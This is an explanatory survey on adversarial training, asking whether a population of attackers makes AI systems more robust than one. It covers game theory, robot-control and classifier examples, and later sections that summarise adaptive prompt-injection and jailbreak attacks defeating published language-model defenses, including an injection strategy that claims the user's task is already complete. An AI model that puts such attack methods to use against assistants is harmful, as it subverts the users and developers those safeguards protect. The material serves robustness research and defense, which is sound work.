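# Training against one adversary or many: does a varied set of attackers make AI systems more robust?

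## The question and the terms it needs

Adversarial training is a way of making an AI system more reliable. A second system, called the adversary or attacker, searches for failures in the first, called the defender, and the defender then trains on those failures. The adversary can be, for example, an algorithm that alters the pixels of an image, an opponent in a game, a force that pushes on a simulated robot, or a language model that writes deceptive text. Developers search for failures rather than only testing at random because random tests miss rare ones. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

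Much of this work uses one adversary. A case from 2019 shows why researchers began to ask whether training against several different adversaries would make a system robust in ways that training against one cannot.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, worked with a game in which two simulated humanoid robots face each other. The runner wins by crossing a finish line, and the blocker wins by preventing that. The runner was already good, since other researchers had trained it against past versions of its opponent for hundreds of millions of time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze this runner and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, with no purpose except to beat it. The new blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 87% of games, because the sight of it threw the runner off. (A runner that could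 not see its opponent's position won 99% of the time.)

The team then trained the runner further against this blocker, and the blocker's win rate fell to around 10%. But when they repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new blocker won at least as often as the first one originally had, this time by lying flat and tripping the runner. A runner trained against both the adversary and an ordinary blocker also lost to a new attack, so adding a second opponent was not enough by itself.

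Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, conjectured that defenders of this kind stayed vulnerable because the adversaries in their training lacked diversity. That is plausible, but the runner may instead have needed stronger attackers or more rounds of the same training. Gleave and colleagues thought more rounds might protect it against a range of adversaries. A trainer who replaces one adversary with five can easily change four things at once: the number of attackers, their variety, their strength and the compute that goes into them.

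### Policies, threat models and games

The robots in that game learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score called the reward. A system's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) states the goal as choosing the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

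No system can withstand an attacker who may do anything, since an attacker with write access to the weights could change them. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the adversary wants, what it knows and what it may change. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could prove the defense wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by much the same criteria.

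Threat models differ a lot between fields. In image classification, a common one lets the adversary change every pixel by up to a small amount. The blocker in the opening case could only move its own body, and the attacker could sample the runner's actions but not inspect its weights. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) lets the adversary add a push to a simulated robot's motor commands, up to a quarter of the robot's own maximum. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly for prompt injection, which is planting instructions in material an AI assistant reads, such as a search result. That attacker may edit a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and query the defender a limited number of times.

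Comparing one adversary with many only makes sense within a threat model. If the adversaries in training could only push on a robot's joints, and the robot later slips on ice, the cause may be the limits on what those adversaries could do, and adding ten more with the same powers might not help.

A game is zero-sum when one player's reward is the negative of the other's. Attack and defense are often, but not always, zero-sum. In GPT-Red's training, the attacker earns reward for a successful attack, while the defender must both resist the attack and finish the user's task, so a defender that does nothing can stop the attack and still fail.

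A best response is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. The blocker that lay on the ground was an attempt at a best response. Because the runner was frozen, the game became an ordinary learning problem with a single learner. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. A pure strategy is a single definite choice, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such choices. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to another, so for any pair of moves at least one player would gain by switching. The only equilibrium, as Murphy notes, is for both players to choose each move at random with probability one third.

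### The max-min objective

Write $\theta$ for the defender's weights, $\omega$ for the adversary's, and $h(\theta,\omega)$ for the score the defender can expect when the two meet. Adversarial training aims at

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\omega}\; h(\theta,\omega).$$

The inner min selects the permitted adversary against which a given defender scores worst, and the outer max selects the defender whose worst score is highest. Work on image classifiers usually measures losses instead of scores, so the max and the min swap places. The defender moves first and the adversary responds, which matches what happens when a developer releases a fixed model and attackers then study it at leisure.

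Vinitsky and colleagues set this beside a more general version, in which each side chooses a distribution over policies, $p$ for the defender and $q$ for the adversary:

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p,\;\omega\sim q}\left[h(\theta,\omega)\right].$$

The two objectives can differ, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, every pure choice has a worst case of −1, so the first objective can't exceed −1. The equal mixture of the three moves averages 0 against any opponent, so the second objective reaches 0.

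Exploitability is how much a newly optimized adversary can gain against a finished, fixed defender. With the same numbers, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because its worst case is 1 below what a player can guarantee, and the equal mixture has an exploitability of 0. Formal definitions vary a little. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the word for the worst-case return itself, while *The Power of Exploiter* (2021) uses it for how far a policy's worst case lies below the equilibrium value. Researchers can't compute the exact worst case for large neural networks, so they train a fresh adversary and take its success as a lower bound on exploitability. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, also consider compute. On one of their definitions, a system is robust if an attacker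 needs a lot of compute to train an adversary that beats it.

The symbol $\omega$ appears only once in the first formula, but the minimum runs over every adversary that the threat model permits. If a trainer could compute that minimum afresh for each candidate defender, a population of adversaries would be unnecessary. Against a fixed defender, the single most damaging adversary does at least as much harm as any mixture, because an average is never lower than the lowest value in it.

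Actual training is much cruder. The trainer alternates between improving one adversary network a little and improving the defender a little against it. The defender trains only against the attacks that this network produces at the time. If it ends up doing well against those attacks but much worse against others that the same threat model permits, it has overfitted to its adversary.

### Four ways to train

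In single-adversary training, the defender trains alongside one adversary network and always faces its current version. In the zero-sum case, the adversary's reward is the negative of the defender's.

An adversary population consists of several such networks, each with its own weights. Vinitsky and colleagues draw one of them at random for each episode, and it is the only adversary that learns from that episode.

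In domain randomization, a designer chooses which features of the environment to treat as uncertain, such as friction or mass, and a program, rather than an adversary, draws new values for them at random. The defender learns to do well on average over those draws, whereas the max-min objective is to do as well as possible in the worst case.

An ensemble is a collection of attackers, models or environments that is fixed before training and does not adapt to the defender. EPOpt, which the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) covers, runs the defender across an ensemble and trains it only on the episodes where it did worst.

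### What counts as one adversary

"A single adversary" can mean one network, one attack algorithm or one distribution of attacks. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Counting adversary networks is the easiest way to measure variety but the least informative, because five networks may all learn the same attack. Vinitsky and colleagues expect this when a defender has only one way to fail. Their method doesn't reward the adversaries for being different, and relies on random starting weights and noise in training to make them differ.

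An attack algorithm is the procedure that does the searching. Adversarial training of image classifiers often uses only such an algorithm, with no adversary network, to compute a new alteration for each picture in one large step or many small ones. In this setting, the worry is about training against a single procedure. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, recounts that adversarial training dealt with single-step attacks, attackers moved on to multi-step ones, and the next defense was then defeated too. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) concludes more generally that robustness is a property of a "model-threat pairing" and not of a model alone. Counted by attack algorithm, the population that Vinitsky and colleagues trained is still one adversary, because the same learning algorithm produced every member.

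In training, the defender faces a distribution of attacks, whatever their source. The important property of that distribution is how many different ways of causing failure it contains. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the strategy of a prompt injection from its wording. Its example of a strategy is telling the assistant that the user's task is already complete, and a thousand rephrasings of that claim would all be the same kind of attack.

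A single network can also produce many kinds of attack. Wallace and colleagues wanted GPT-Red to produce diverse types of attack even for the same goal, so that developers could train against it "without requiring many different specialized attacker models". GPT-Red is one adversary if we count networks but, if the design works, many if we count kinds of attack. If a defender trained on its attacks turned out to be robust, that would weaken the case for using many networks but not the case for using many kinds of attack.

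### What "cannot" may mean

If training against a population of adversaries produces a more robust defender than training against one, there are at least three possible reasons why the single adversary was less effective.

A single adversary may be unable to represent the variety that the defender needs to meet. Standard policies in robot control give, for each situation, either one definite action or a random draw from a bell curve around one action. If an adversary of the first kind pushes left in some situation, the defender can count on never being pushed right there, although the threat model permits both. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with a robot walking in a crosswind. A population of adversaries would solve this problem, but a single network with a random input might too. Given a coin flip at the start of each episode, for example, it could push left in some episodes and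 right in others. Vinitsky and colleagues leave open whether the advantage of a population would then disappear.

The fault may instead lie in training, if a robust defender exists among the networks the trainer could have produced but learning against one opponent does not lead to it. Two networks that learn at the same time can keep reacting to each other indefinitely. Murphy explains that simultaneous gradient updates may never converge even in games with two players and two actions each, although if they do, they converge to an equilibrium. A known fix for these small games, which adds no players, is to have each player learn slowly while winning and fast while losing. A population of adversaries might help in a different way, because when the defender adapts too closely to one, the others can still exploit the resulting weakness.

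The most modest claim is that one adversary might eventually find every important weakness, but might find too few of them with the compute that anyone is willing to spend. He and colleagues point out that rewarding only successful attacks tends to reinforce whatever already works, so extra compute can go into repeating similar attacks. But training a population of adversaries doesn't necessarily save compute. Vinitsky and colleagues hold the total number of training steps constant, so each of five adversaries gets about a fifth of the experience that a lone one would. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on learning competitive behavior, makes the related point that a finite budget forces trainers to cut each best response short, which fills the population with under-trained policies.

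These explanations call for different evidence. A mathematical example in which no single pure adversary suffices supports the claim about representation, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises in real training. Comparing one adversary with five at equal total compute can show that the population helped, but not why, since the population would win under all three explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the single adversary. If giving it a random input closes the gap, the problem was probably representation. If giving it several times the compute closes the gap, the problem was probably the budget. If a new update rule closes the gap with the network and compute unchanged, that points to the training.

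A language model samples its text piece by piece, so it can produce quite different attacks from the same instructions, and one network can represent a mixture of strategies. When a single language-model attacker gives its defender too little variety, the more likely causes are how it was trained and how much compute it had, rather than a limit on what one network can represent.

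## Why one adversary may not be enough

The defender with the best worst-case performance may be one that copes with a mixture of attacks but isn't the best response to any single attack. Training can find such a defender only by exposing it to that mixture. The usual adversary policies in robot control can't supply the mixture, because they can't pick one of two opposite attacks and stick to it for a whole episode. So the defender learns to cancel the attack it meets and remains vulnerable to the opposite one. Vinitsky and colleagues argue along these lines for training against several adversaries. The argument is sound for some games, but there are several ways to do without multiple adversaries, and it is less clear how often real training needs them.

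### A robot in a crosswind

Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. They give no scores for this example, but invented ones make the reasoning easy to check. Suppose the wind keeps its direction for a whole episode, and the robot must choose how to walk before it knows the direction.

| Way of walking | Wind from the north | Wind from the south | Worst case |
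|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Walk carefully | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the wind always comes from the north, the robot's best response is to lean north, which scores 10. Its worst-case score is 0, because a wind from the south would topple it. Vinitsky and colleagues add that such a robot may become unstable even in still air, because it keeps pushing against a force that is no longer there.

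Suppose the wind comes from the north in a share $x$ of the episodes. Leaning north averages $10x$, leaning south averages $10(1-x)$, and careful walking always scores 7. Careful walking is therefore the best response whenever $x$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, though leaning one way ties with it at each end of that range. The adversary doesn't need an exact mixture to produce this result.

The max-min objective over single policies selects careful walking, with a value of 7. Optimizing over distributions of policies also gives 7, because no way of walking averages more than 7 against an even mix of winds. But there is no equilibrium in single policies, because whichever wind the adversary commits to, the robot does better by leaning than by walking carefully.

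This is a problem when training alternates between the robot's and the adversary's best responses. If the wind blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. The adversary then switches to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south, the adversary switches back, and the cycle repeats for as long as training lasts. The robot never learns to walk carefully, and even one that started out walking carefully would stop as soon as the adversary settled on a direction.

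An adversary could end the cycle by choosing randomly between steady winds from either side, but standard policies don't do this. A deterministic policy can't randomize, and a Gaussian policy draws a new push from a bell curve at every time step, so pushes from the two sides largely cancel. If each push has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total over 100 steps is typically around 10, whereas a steady wind of strength 1 adds up to 100. The robot therefore learns that wind averages out. If the Gaussian adversary is less random and favors one side, the robot can lean against that side.

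A robot with memory could do better than any row of the table by sensing the wind's direction in its first few steps and then leaning the right way. But sensing the direction gives no advantage if the wind always comes from one side during training, so a mixture of winds would still be useful.

### When training on the average goes wrong

Suppose that careful walking scores 4 instead of 7. Leaning to one side averages 5 against an even mix of north and south winds, so a robot trained on the average score will learn to lean. Its worst-case score is then 0, when careful walking would have guaranteed 4. A robot that flipped a coin before each episode to decide which way to lean would average 5 whichever way the wind blew, provided the adversary couldn't see the coin.

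Training against a uniformly drawn population is therefore not the same as training for the worst case. The even mix is the adversary's optimal strategy, since it holds every robot to an average of 5. So a population can reach the optimal mix of attacks and still train a defender that is a best response to that mix but loses completely to one of the attacks in it.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) argue that the method of Vinitsky and colleagues gives too little weight to the worst adversaries because it averages over all of them. Their own method trains the defender on its average score against the $k$ adversaries that currently hurt it most. With one north wind and one south wind, setting $k=1$ means the robot compares worst cases of 0, 0 and 4, so it walks carefully. With $k=2$, the method becomes the uniform average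 again, and the robot leans. But a defender that attends only to its worst case may become too cautious, especially if the threat model permits attacks that would hardly ever occur, so Dong and colleagues don't simply recommend $k=1$. They suspect that averaging helped Vinitsky and colleagues partly by making the defender less cautious.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which each side has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random, which is called a mixed strategy. Every such game has a value $V$. The defender has a mixed strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least $V$ against any adversary, and the adversary has one that limits any defender to an average of at most $V$. So it doesn't matter which side commits to its mixed strategy first.

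Without mixing, the score can depend heavily on who chooses first. When careful walking scores 7, a robot that must choose first can guarantee 7, but a robot that sees the wind first gets 10. With mixing, the value is 7 in either order. When careful walking scores 4, the robot can guarantee 4 if it chooses first and gets 10 if it sees the wind first, and the value with mixing is 5. The robot itself has to mix only when careful walking scores 4.

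In a finite game, an optimal mixture never needs more attacks than the defender has strategies. If the defender has $m$ strategies, a mixture affects it only through $m$ numbers, the average score of each strategy against that mixture. If we plot every pure attack as a point with those $m$ coordinates, the mixtures fill the convex shape that the points span. An optimal mixture lies on the surface of this shape, because from any point inside it the adversary could still lower all $m$ scores at once. Any point on the surface is a mixture of at most $m$ pure attacks. The robot has three ways of walking, so three attacks would always be enough, and in this example two are enough. A neural network has so many possible strategies that this limit has no practical use.

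Maurice Sion later extended the theorem to continuous strategies. His version requires a score that is concave in the maximizing player's strategy and convex in the minimizing player's, with strategy sets that are convex and compact (roughly, bounded and including their own edges). *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) explains why this version does not cover neural networks when their weights are the strategies. The sets of weights are unbounded, which a trainer can fix by capping the weights. The lack of concavity and convexity is harder to fix. For the adversary, convexity would mean that averaging the weights of two adversaries gives one that does at least as much damage as the two do on average. But averaging the weights of a north-wind adversary and a south-wind adversary might give one that produces no wind and so does little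 damage to a careful walker.

With the objective over distributions, an equilibrium exists if the weights are bounded and the score is continuous, because the average score is linear in each player's distribution. Gidel and colleagues object that working with distributions over a neural network's weights is impractical. Even if an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it.

### One network with a random seed

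A single adversary network could produce the same mixture of winds as a population if it took a coin flip as an extra input. The flip would have to stay hidden from the robot, which could otherwise lean the right way every time.

Gidel and colleagues prove that one larger network can closely approximate an even mixture of $K$ small ReLU networks (a common type), each of which turns a single random number into an output. The size of the larger network grows only in proportion to $K$. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, had a similar random input. Its policy received a variable describing how to open the game, which the developers sampled from the play of human experts.

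Gidel and colleagues also give an upper bound on how many networks a near-optimal mixture needs. When payoffs are linear in each player's model, the bound grows with the number of weights in the opponent's network and with the inverse square of the permitted error. The bound can be very large, though they expect far fewer networks to be enough in practice. Combining the two results, they show that a single pair of sufficiently large networks can reach an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no smaller network can gain much against either one, though a larger network might still beat them.

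One team trained neural networks to play a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders with equal armies divide their troops among three battlefields and each tries to outnumber the other on as many as possible. A commander who always divides the army the same way is easy to beat. The team gave each player one network with a random input, which let it vary its choice, and trained the pair with ordinary gradient steps. As training went on, a newly computed best response gained less and less against them. So one network per side can learn a useful mixture of strategies when it has a random input, at least in a small game.

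It may be harder to get an adversary in robot control to vary its attacks with its random seed. If a robot leans north, the most damaging wind comes from the south whatever the seed, so training pushes the adversary toward the same wind every time. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for image classifiers, some deterministic attack is always a best response to a given defender, even if the defender is random. An adversary benefits from mixing its attacks only because the defender would otherwise adapt.

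The members of a population are all trained toward the same goal, and only their separate starting weights and training make them differ. Suppose each of five adversaries starts as a north wind or a south wind with equal chance. Of the 32 possible line-ups, 20 are split three to two. The robot then meets the more common wind in 60% of episodes, which is within the range that favors careful walking when it scores 7. Once the robot walks carefully, both winds do equally well and no adversary gains by switching. In the other 12 line-ups, at least four adversaries are the same wind, so the robot leans. On a real task, the trainer doesn't know how wide the useful range is, or whether random starting weights will produce different attacks at all.

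### Searching for the worst case directly

A trainer who can find the worst attack on any defender doesn't need a population of adversaries, but only if the trainer also chooses the defender by its worst-case score. If the robot instead optimizes fully against the one worst wind the adversary has just found, it will still go through the same cycle.

Taking small steps can also solve the problem. Suppose the robot can lean by any amount, and its worst case improves steadily as it comes upright. A robot that leans slightly north meets a south wind and straightens up. If it tips slightly too far, it meets a north wind and comes back. It ends up close to upright against a single adversary, as long as the wind changes direction each time the robot passes the middle. An adversary that is a neural network usually can't change its attack that fast, and the robot keeps leaning further the wrong way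 while the adversary adapts.

Dong and colleagues prove that adding adversaries to the ordinary max-min objective doesn't change which defenders are optimal when all the adversaries learn but only the most damaging one counts. They conclude that the benefit of extra adversaries "lies in the optimization process". The uniform average over adversaries that Vinitsky and colleagues use also gives the same optimal defenders if every adversary exactly minimizes the defender's score, because the average then equals that minimum.

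On this account, a population helps the search for strong attacks. A lone adversary that improves by gradient steps can get stuck on a mediocre attack, while several adversaries with different starting points explore more of the possible attacks. Dong and colleagues support this with a theorem about fixed sets of adversaries. If the members are different enough and leave no gaps, the worst of them comes within $\epsilon$ of the true worst case. They estimate that this takes about $1/\epsilon$ adversaries. That seems optimistic, because the theorem gives only a minimum, and the set may have to be far larger when adversaries can differ in many independent ways. They also concede that constructing such a set is intractable, so their method has the adversaries learn instead of fixing them in advance.

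### Looking for a mixed equilibrium with noise

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, target the objective over distributions while training only one defender and one adversary. They treat each network's weights as a sample from a distribution. In every round, each network takes several gradient steps against a fixed copy of the other, with random noise added to each step. It then moves partway toward a running average of the weights it has passed through. Because the noise keeps the weights changing, the weights visited over time form something like a mixture, though the final output is still one pair of networks.

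Their main theoretical example has a single number for each player. The defender chooses $\theta$ to maximize, and the adversary chooses $\omega$ to minimize,

$$f(\theta,\omega)=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega,$$

with both numbers between −2 and 2. The equilibrium is at $(0,0)$. But both gradients also vanish wherever $\theta\omega=0.5$, and those points are not equilibria. At $\theta=1$ and $\omega=0.5$, for example, the defender scores −0.25, the lowest score it could get against that adversary. It has no slope to follow, although moving to $\theta=0$ would raise its score to 0. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient training, in the limit of small steps, ends at one of these false solutions whenever it starts with $\theta\omega$ above 0.5. Their noisy method moves away from them on average, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof that it reaches the equilibrium.

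In this example the pure and mixed equilibria are the same point, so the noise helps even though no mixture is needed. Kamalaruban and colleagues claim that their training algorithm is more stable, but leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal than a pure one.

They also tested the method on eight simulated control tasks. An adversary supplied 10% of each action during training, and the team then changed the robots' mass and friction to test robustness. Over five runs per task, the noisy method was generally more robust than two gradient methods without the noise, and it succeeded on an inverted pendulum where earlier adversarial training had failed. But the team also trained a defender with the same kind of noise and no adversary, and it did at least as well as defenders that the gradient methods trained against an adversary. The noise alone may therefore account for much of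 the improvement, so the experiments are weak evidence that a mixture of attacks was responsible.

### Randomized image classifiers

Theorists have studied the choice between pure and mixed strategies most closely for image classifiers. In their version of the game, the adversary may shift each input by a small distance, and the classifier tries to minimize its error rate under attack, called the adversarial risk. Most of this work is about randomizing the defender, but it also shows when the attacker needs a mixed strategy.

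Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that the game between classifier and adversary has no pure equilibrium if the adversary is penalized even slightly for the changes it makes. Such an adversary moves only the inputs that are close enough to the classifier's decision boundary to be pushed across it. The classifier's best response is to relabel the strip beside the boundary, which creates a new boundary and new inputs to attack. Without the penalty, there can be a trivial equilibrium in which the adversary shifts every input toward the boundary, including those it cannot push across, and the classifier has no better response.

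Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defense, because a different attack always becomes optimal after the classifier adapts. This cycle means the game has no pure equilibrium, which is a pair of fixed strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone. However, a fixed strategy can still have the best worst case in such a game, so the lack of a pure equilibrium doesn't rule out a good deterministic defender.

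They also prove that, in their penalized game, a suitable mixture of two classifiers beats any given deterministic one, where the second classifier is the best response to the attack on the first. In their illustration, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier and seven succeed after adversarial training. If the defender instead picks between the two classifiers at random, an average of 6.5 succeed.

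Meunier and colleagues give a smaller example in which both sides need to mix. Half of the inputs belong to class A and are at 0 on a line. The other half belong to class B and are split equally between −1 and 1. The adversary can move any input by up to 1. One classifier assigns everything to the left of −½ to class B, and another assigns everything to the right of ½ to class B. The adversary can fool either classifier on every input, so each has an adversarial risk of 1. If the defender flips a coin to choose between them, the adversary must move each class A input left or right, and either move fools only one classifier, so the risk falls to ¾.

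If the adversary always moved class A inputs to the right, the defender could drop the right-hand classifier and reduce its risk to ½. The adversary prevents this by choosing directions at random. It has the same need to randomize whenever a trainer improves a defender against a given set of attacks, because the attacker then commits first. Meunier and colleagues also prove that if the classifier can randomize, the game always has at least approximate mixed equilibria, and an exact one when the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers.

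A classifier that assigns every input to class A does better than the coin flip. It gets all of class B wrong, but no attack can make it worse, so its risk is ½. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with two classes, for any randomized classifier some deterministic classifier does at least as well. That classifier comes from applying a threshold to the randomized classifier's probabilities. In the example, a threshold below ½ gives a classifier with risk 1, a threshold above ½ gives the one that always answers A, with risk ½, and the coin flip's risk of ¾ is the average of the two.

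Randomizing can therefore help only when the defender has a restricted choice of classifiers, as it does in practice with networks of a fixed size. Even then, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show, there must be inputs on which an attacker can fool some of the classifiers but not all of them at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the exact condition for two classifiers. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their adversarial risks, and let $P$ be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either one but never both with the same change. Randomizing beats the better classifier exactly when

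$$P>|\eta_1-\eta_2|.$$

The best mixture is then always even, with a risk of $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$. For the example on the line, the risk is $\tfrac12(1+1-\tfrac12)=\tfrac34$. In practice $P$ tends to be small, because a change that fools one network often fools another.

The condition helps explain why two teams later broke Pinot and colleagues' defense with stronger attacks. Pinot and colleagues had reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag, one of the two teams, point out that an attacker could fool the defense's second classifier on every input. This made the gap between the two risks large and the condition hard to meet.

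The theorem favoring deterministic classifiers covers only two classes. For more than two, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that randomization can play a crucial role. The measured benefit has so far been modest. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using attacks designed for the whole mixture. The mixtures improved on a single adversarially trained network by a little over 1%. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times with four. Meunier and colleagues kept the better of two runs for each set-up and cautioned that the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

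## How to tell whether a defender has overfitted to its attackers

To measure how far a defender has overfitted to the attackers in its training, a researcher freezes it and trains a new attacker against it. If the training attackers succeed against the finished defender at a rate $A_{\text{train}}$ and the new attacker at a rate $A_{\text{new}}$, the overfitting gap is

$$\text{gap}=A_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{train}}.$$

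The old blocker won around 10% of games against the runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained, while the new blocker won at least 87%.

A defender can have a small gap and still be weak. If both attackers win 90% of the time, the gap is zero, so evaluations need to report $A_{\text{new}}$ too. Some gap is also normal, because the new attacker faces a fixed defender, while the training attackers faced one that kept changing. The gap is therefore most useful for comparing defenders. If a defender trained against a population has a lower $A_{\text{new}}$ and a smaller gap than one trained against a single adversary, and the new attackers had equal budgets, the population probably reduced overfitting.

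In small games, a researcher can calculate the exact best response to a defender instead of using a new attacker. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a finished player with linear programming. For larger systems, researchers rely on tests of varying severity.

### From borrowed attackers to human ones

The mildest test pits a defender against attackers from another training run. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of game players several times, changing only the random seed, and then matched players from different runs. In laser tag on a small map, pairs that had trained together earned 30.44 points on average and mixed pairs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. In two other games, where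 the players had little need to react to each other, the loss was at most 2.2%. When each player instead trained against a mixture of policies, the laser-tag losses fell to between 5.5% and 15%. These scores add up both players' points, so they measure reliance on a familiar opponent and not the worst case. Vinitsky and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated robots.

A large loss in a swap test is good evidence of overfitting, but a small loss is only weak evidence of robustness. Nobody optimized the borrowed attackers against this defender, and training with the same algorithm may have led them all to the same attack.

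A harder test freezes the defender and trains a new attacker against it, with the same algorithm and powers as the training attackers. This can find weaknesses that the defender acquired while adapting to its earlier opponents. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) introduces a general attacker of this type for two-player games and tests it on simple poker strategies whose exploitability can be calculated. The attacker found at least 98.9% of the possible gain against a player that always folds and against one that acts at random, but only 69% against one that always calls. An older method, designed for poker, found 99.1% against the player that always calls but only 64.6% against the random one.

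A thorough evaluation also tests the defender against a new kind of attack within the threat model, such as one that uses a different search method or a strategy absent from training. If the defender resists the familiar attacks but fails against the new one, it has learned to block those attacks without learning to stop an attacker from reaching the same goal another way.

A generally strong opponent can't replace an attacker dedicated to exploiting the defender. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unexploitable player against a weak one, and the stronger player won only 30% of what a best response would have won. An equilibrium strategy protects a player from losing but isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

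Human attackers are usually the hardest test because they can invent strategies that no one programmed. They are also expensive, vary widely in skill and are hard to hold to a fixed budget.

### Twelve defenses under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) applied the harder tests to 12 published defenses for language models. Some target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content out of a model. The defenses work by adding instructions to the prompt, training on known attacks, filtering suspicious text or running a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which typically used fixed attacks or weak optimizers.

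For each defense, the team chose an attack it expected to work from three automated families (reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and gradient methods). It also ran a competition for human attackers. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, and 71% of the time against a filter called PIGuard, one of the more resistant.

A fixed test can greatly overstate a model's robustness, as it did for Meta SecAlign, a version of the Llama 3.3 70B model trained to resist prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistants that use tools, a fixed attack succeeded in 35% of cases against the original model and 5% against the trained one. Adaptive search succeeded in 100% of cases against the original and 96% against the trained model, although training raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

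Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize, as earlier work on image classifiers had found. They add that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness in image classifiers when the attacks were optimized during training, though only against the kinds of attack used. So the failure of Meta SecAlign is evidence against fixed training sets, but little evidence about whether several adaptive adversaries would be better than one. An adaptive objective doesn't guarantee robustness either, since the team also got past Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a minimax objective.

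More than 500 people entered the human competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search attack succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

The 100% figure is the combined result of a crowd, often hundreds of people per scenario, compared with a single run of the search. It doesn't separate the effects of the attackers' number, variety, skill and effort. Nasr and colleagues expect that running the search several times from scratch would narrow the difference.

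### A new attacker for each defended model

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) comes closer to a controlled measurement of the gap. It compares two ways to train a model to treat a prompt containing an attack like the clean version of the same prompt. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to give the answer it gave to the clean prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches it to have the same internal activations as it had on the clean prompt, just before it begins to respond. Both used the same pairs of prompts.

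The team trained a separate small language model to attack each finished model, defended or not, and gave every attacker the same number of attempts, about 19,200. The table shows prompt injection success rates on one benchmark, first for fixed attacks and then for the newly trained attacker.

| Model | No defense | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% → 100% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 0.2% → 63.0% |
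| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% → 96.3% | 2.5% → 94.4% | 0.7% → 59.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% → 100% | 27.6% → 57.4% | 39.3% → 37.0% |

The first number in each cell is the average success rate of single attempts, and the second is the share of cases broken by at least one of eight attempts. For the Qwen models, most of the increase must come from better attacks rather than this difference in measurement. If single attempts succeed 2.5% of the time on average, eight of them can break at most 8 × 2.5% = 20% of cases, but the new attacker broke 94.4%.

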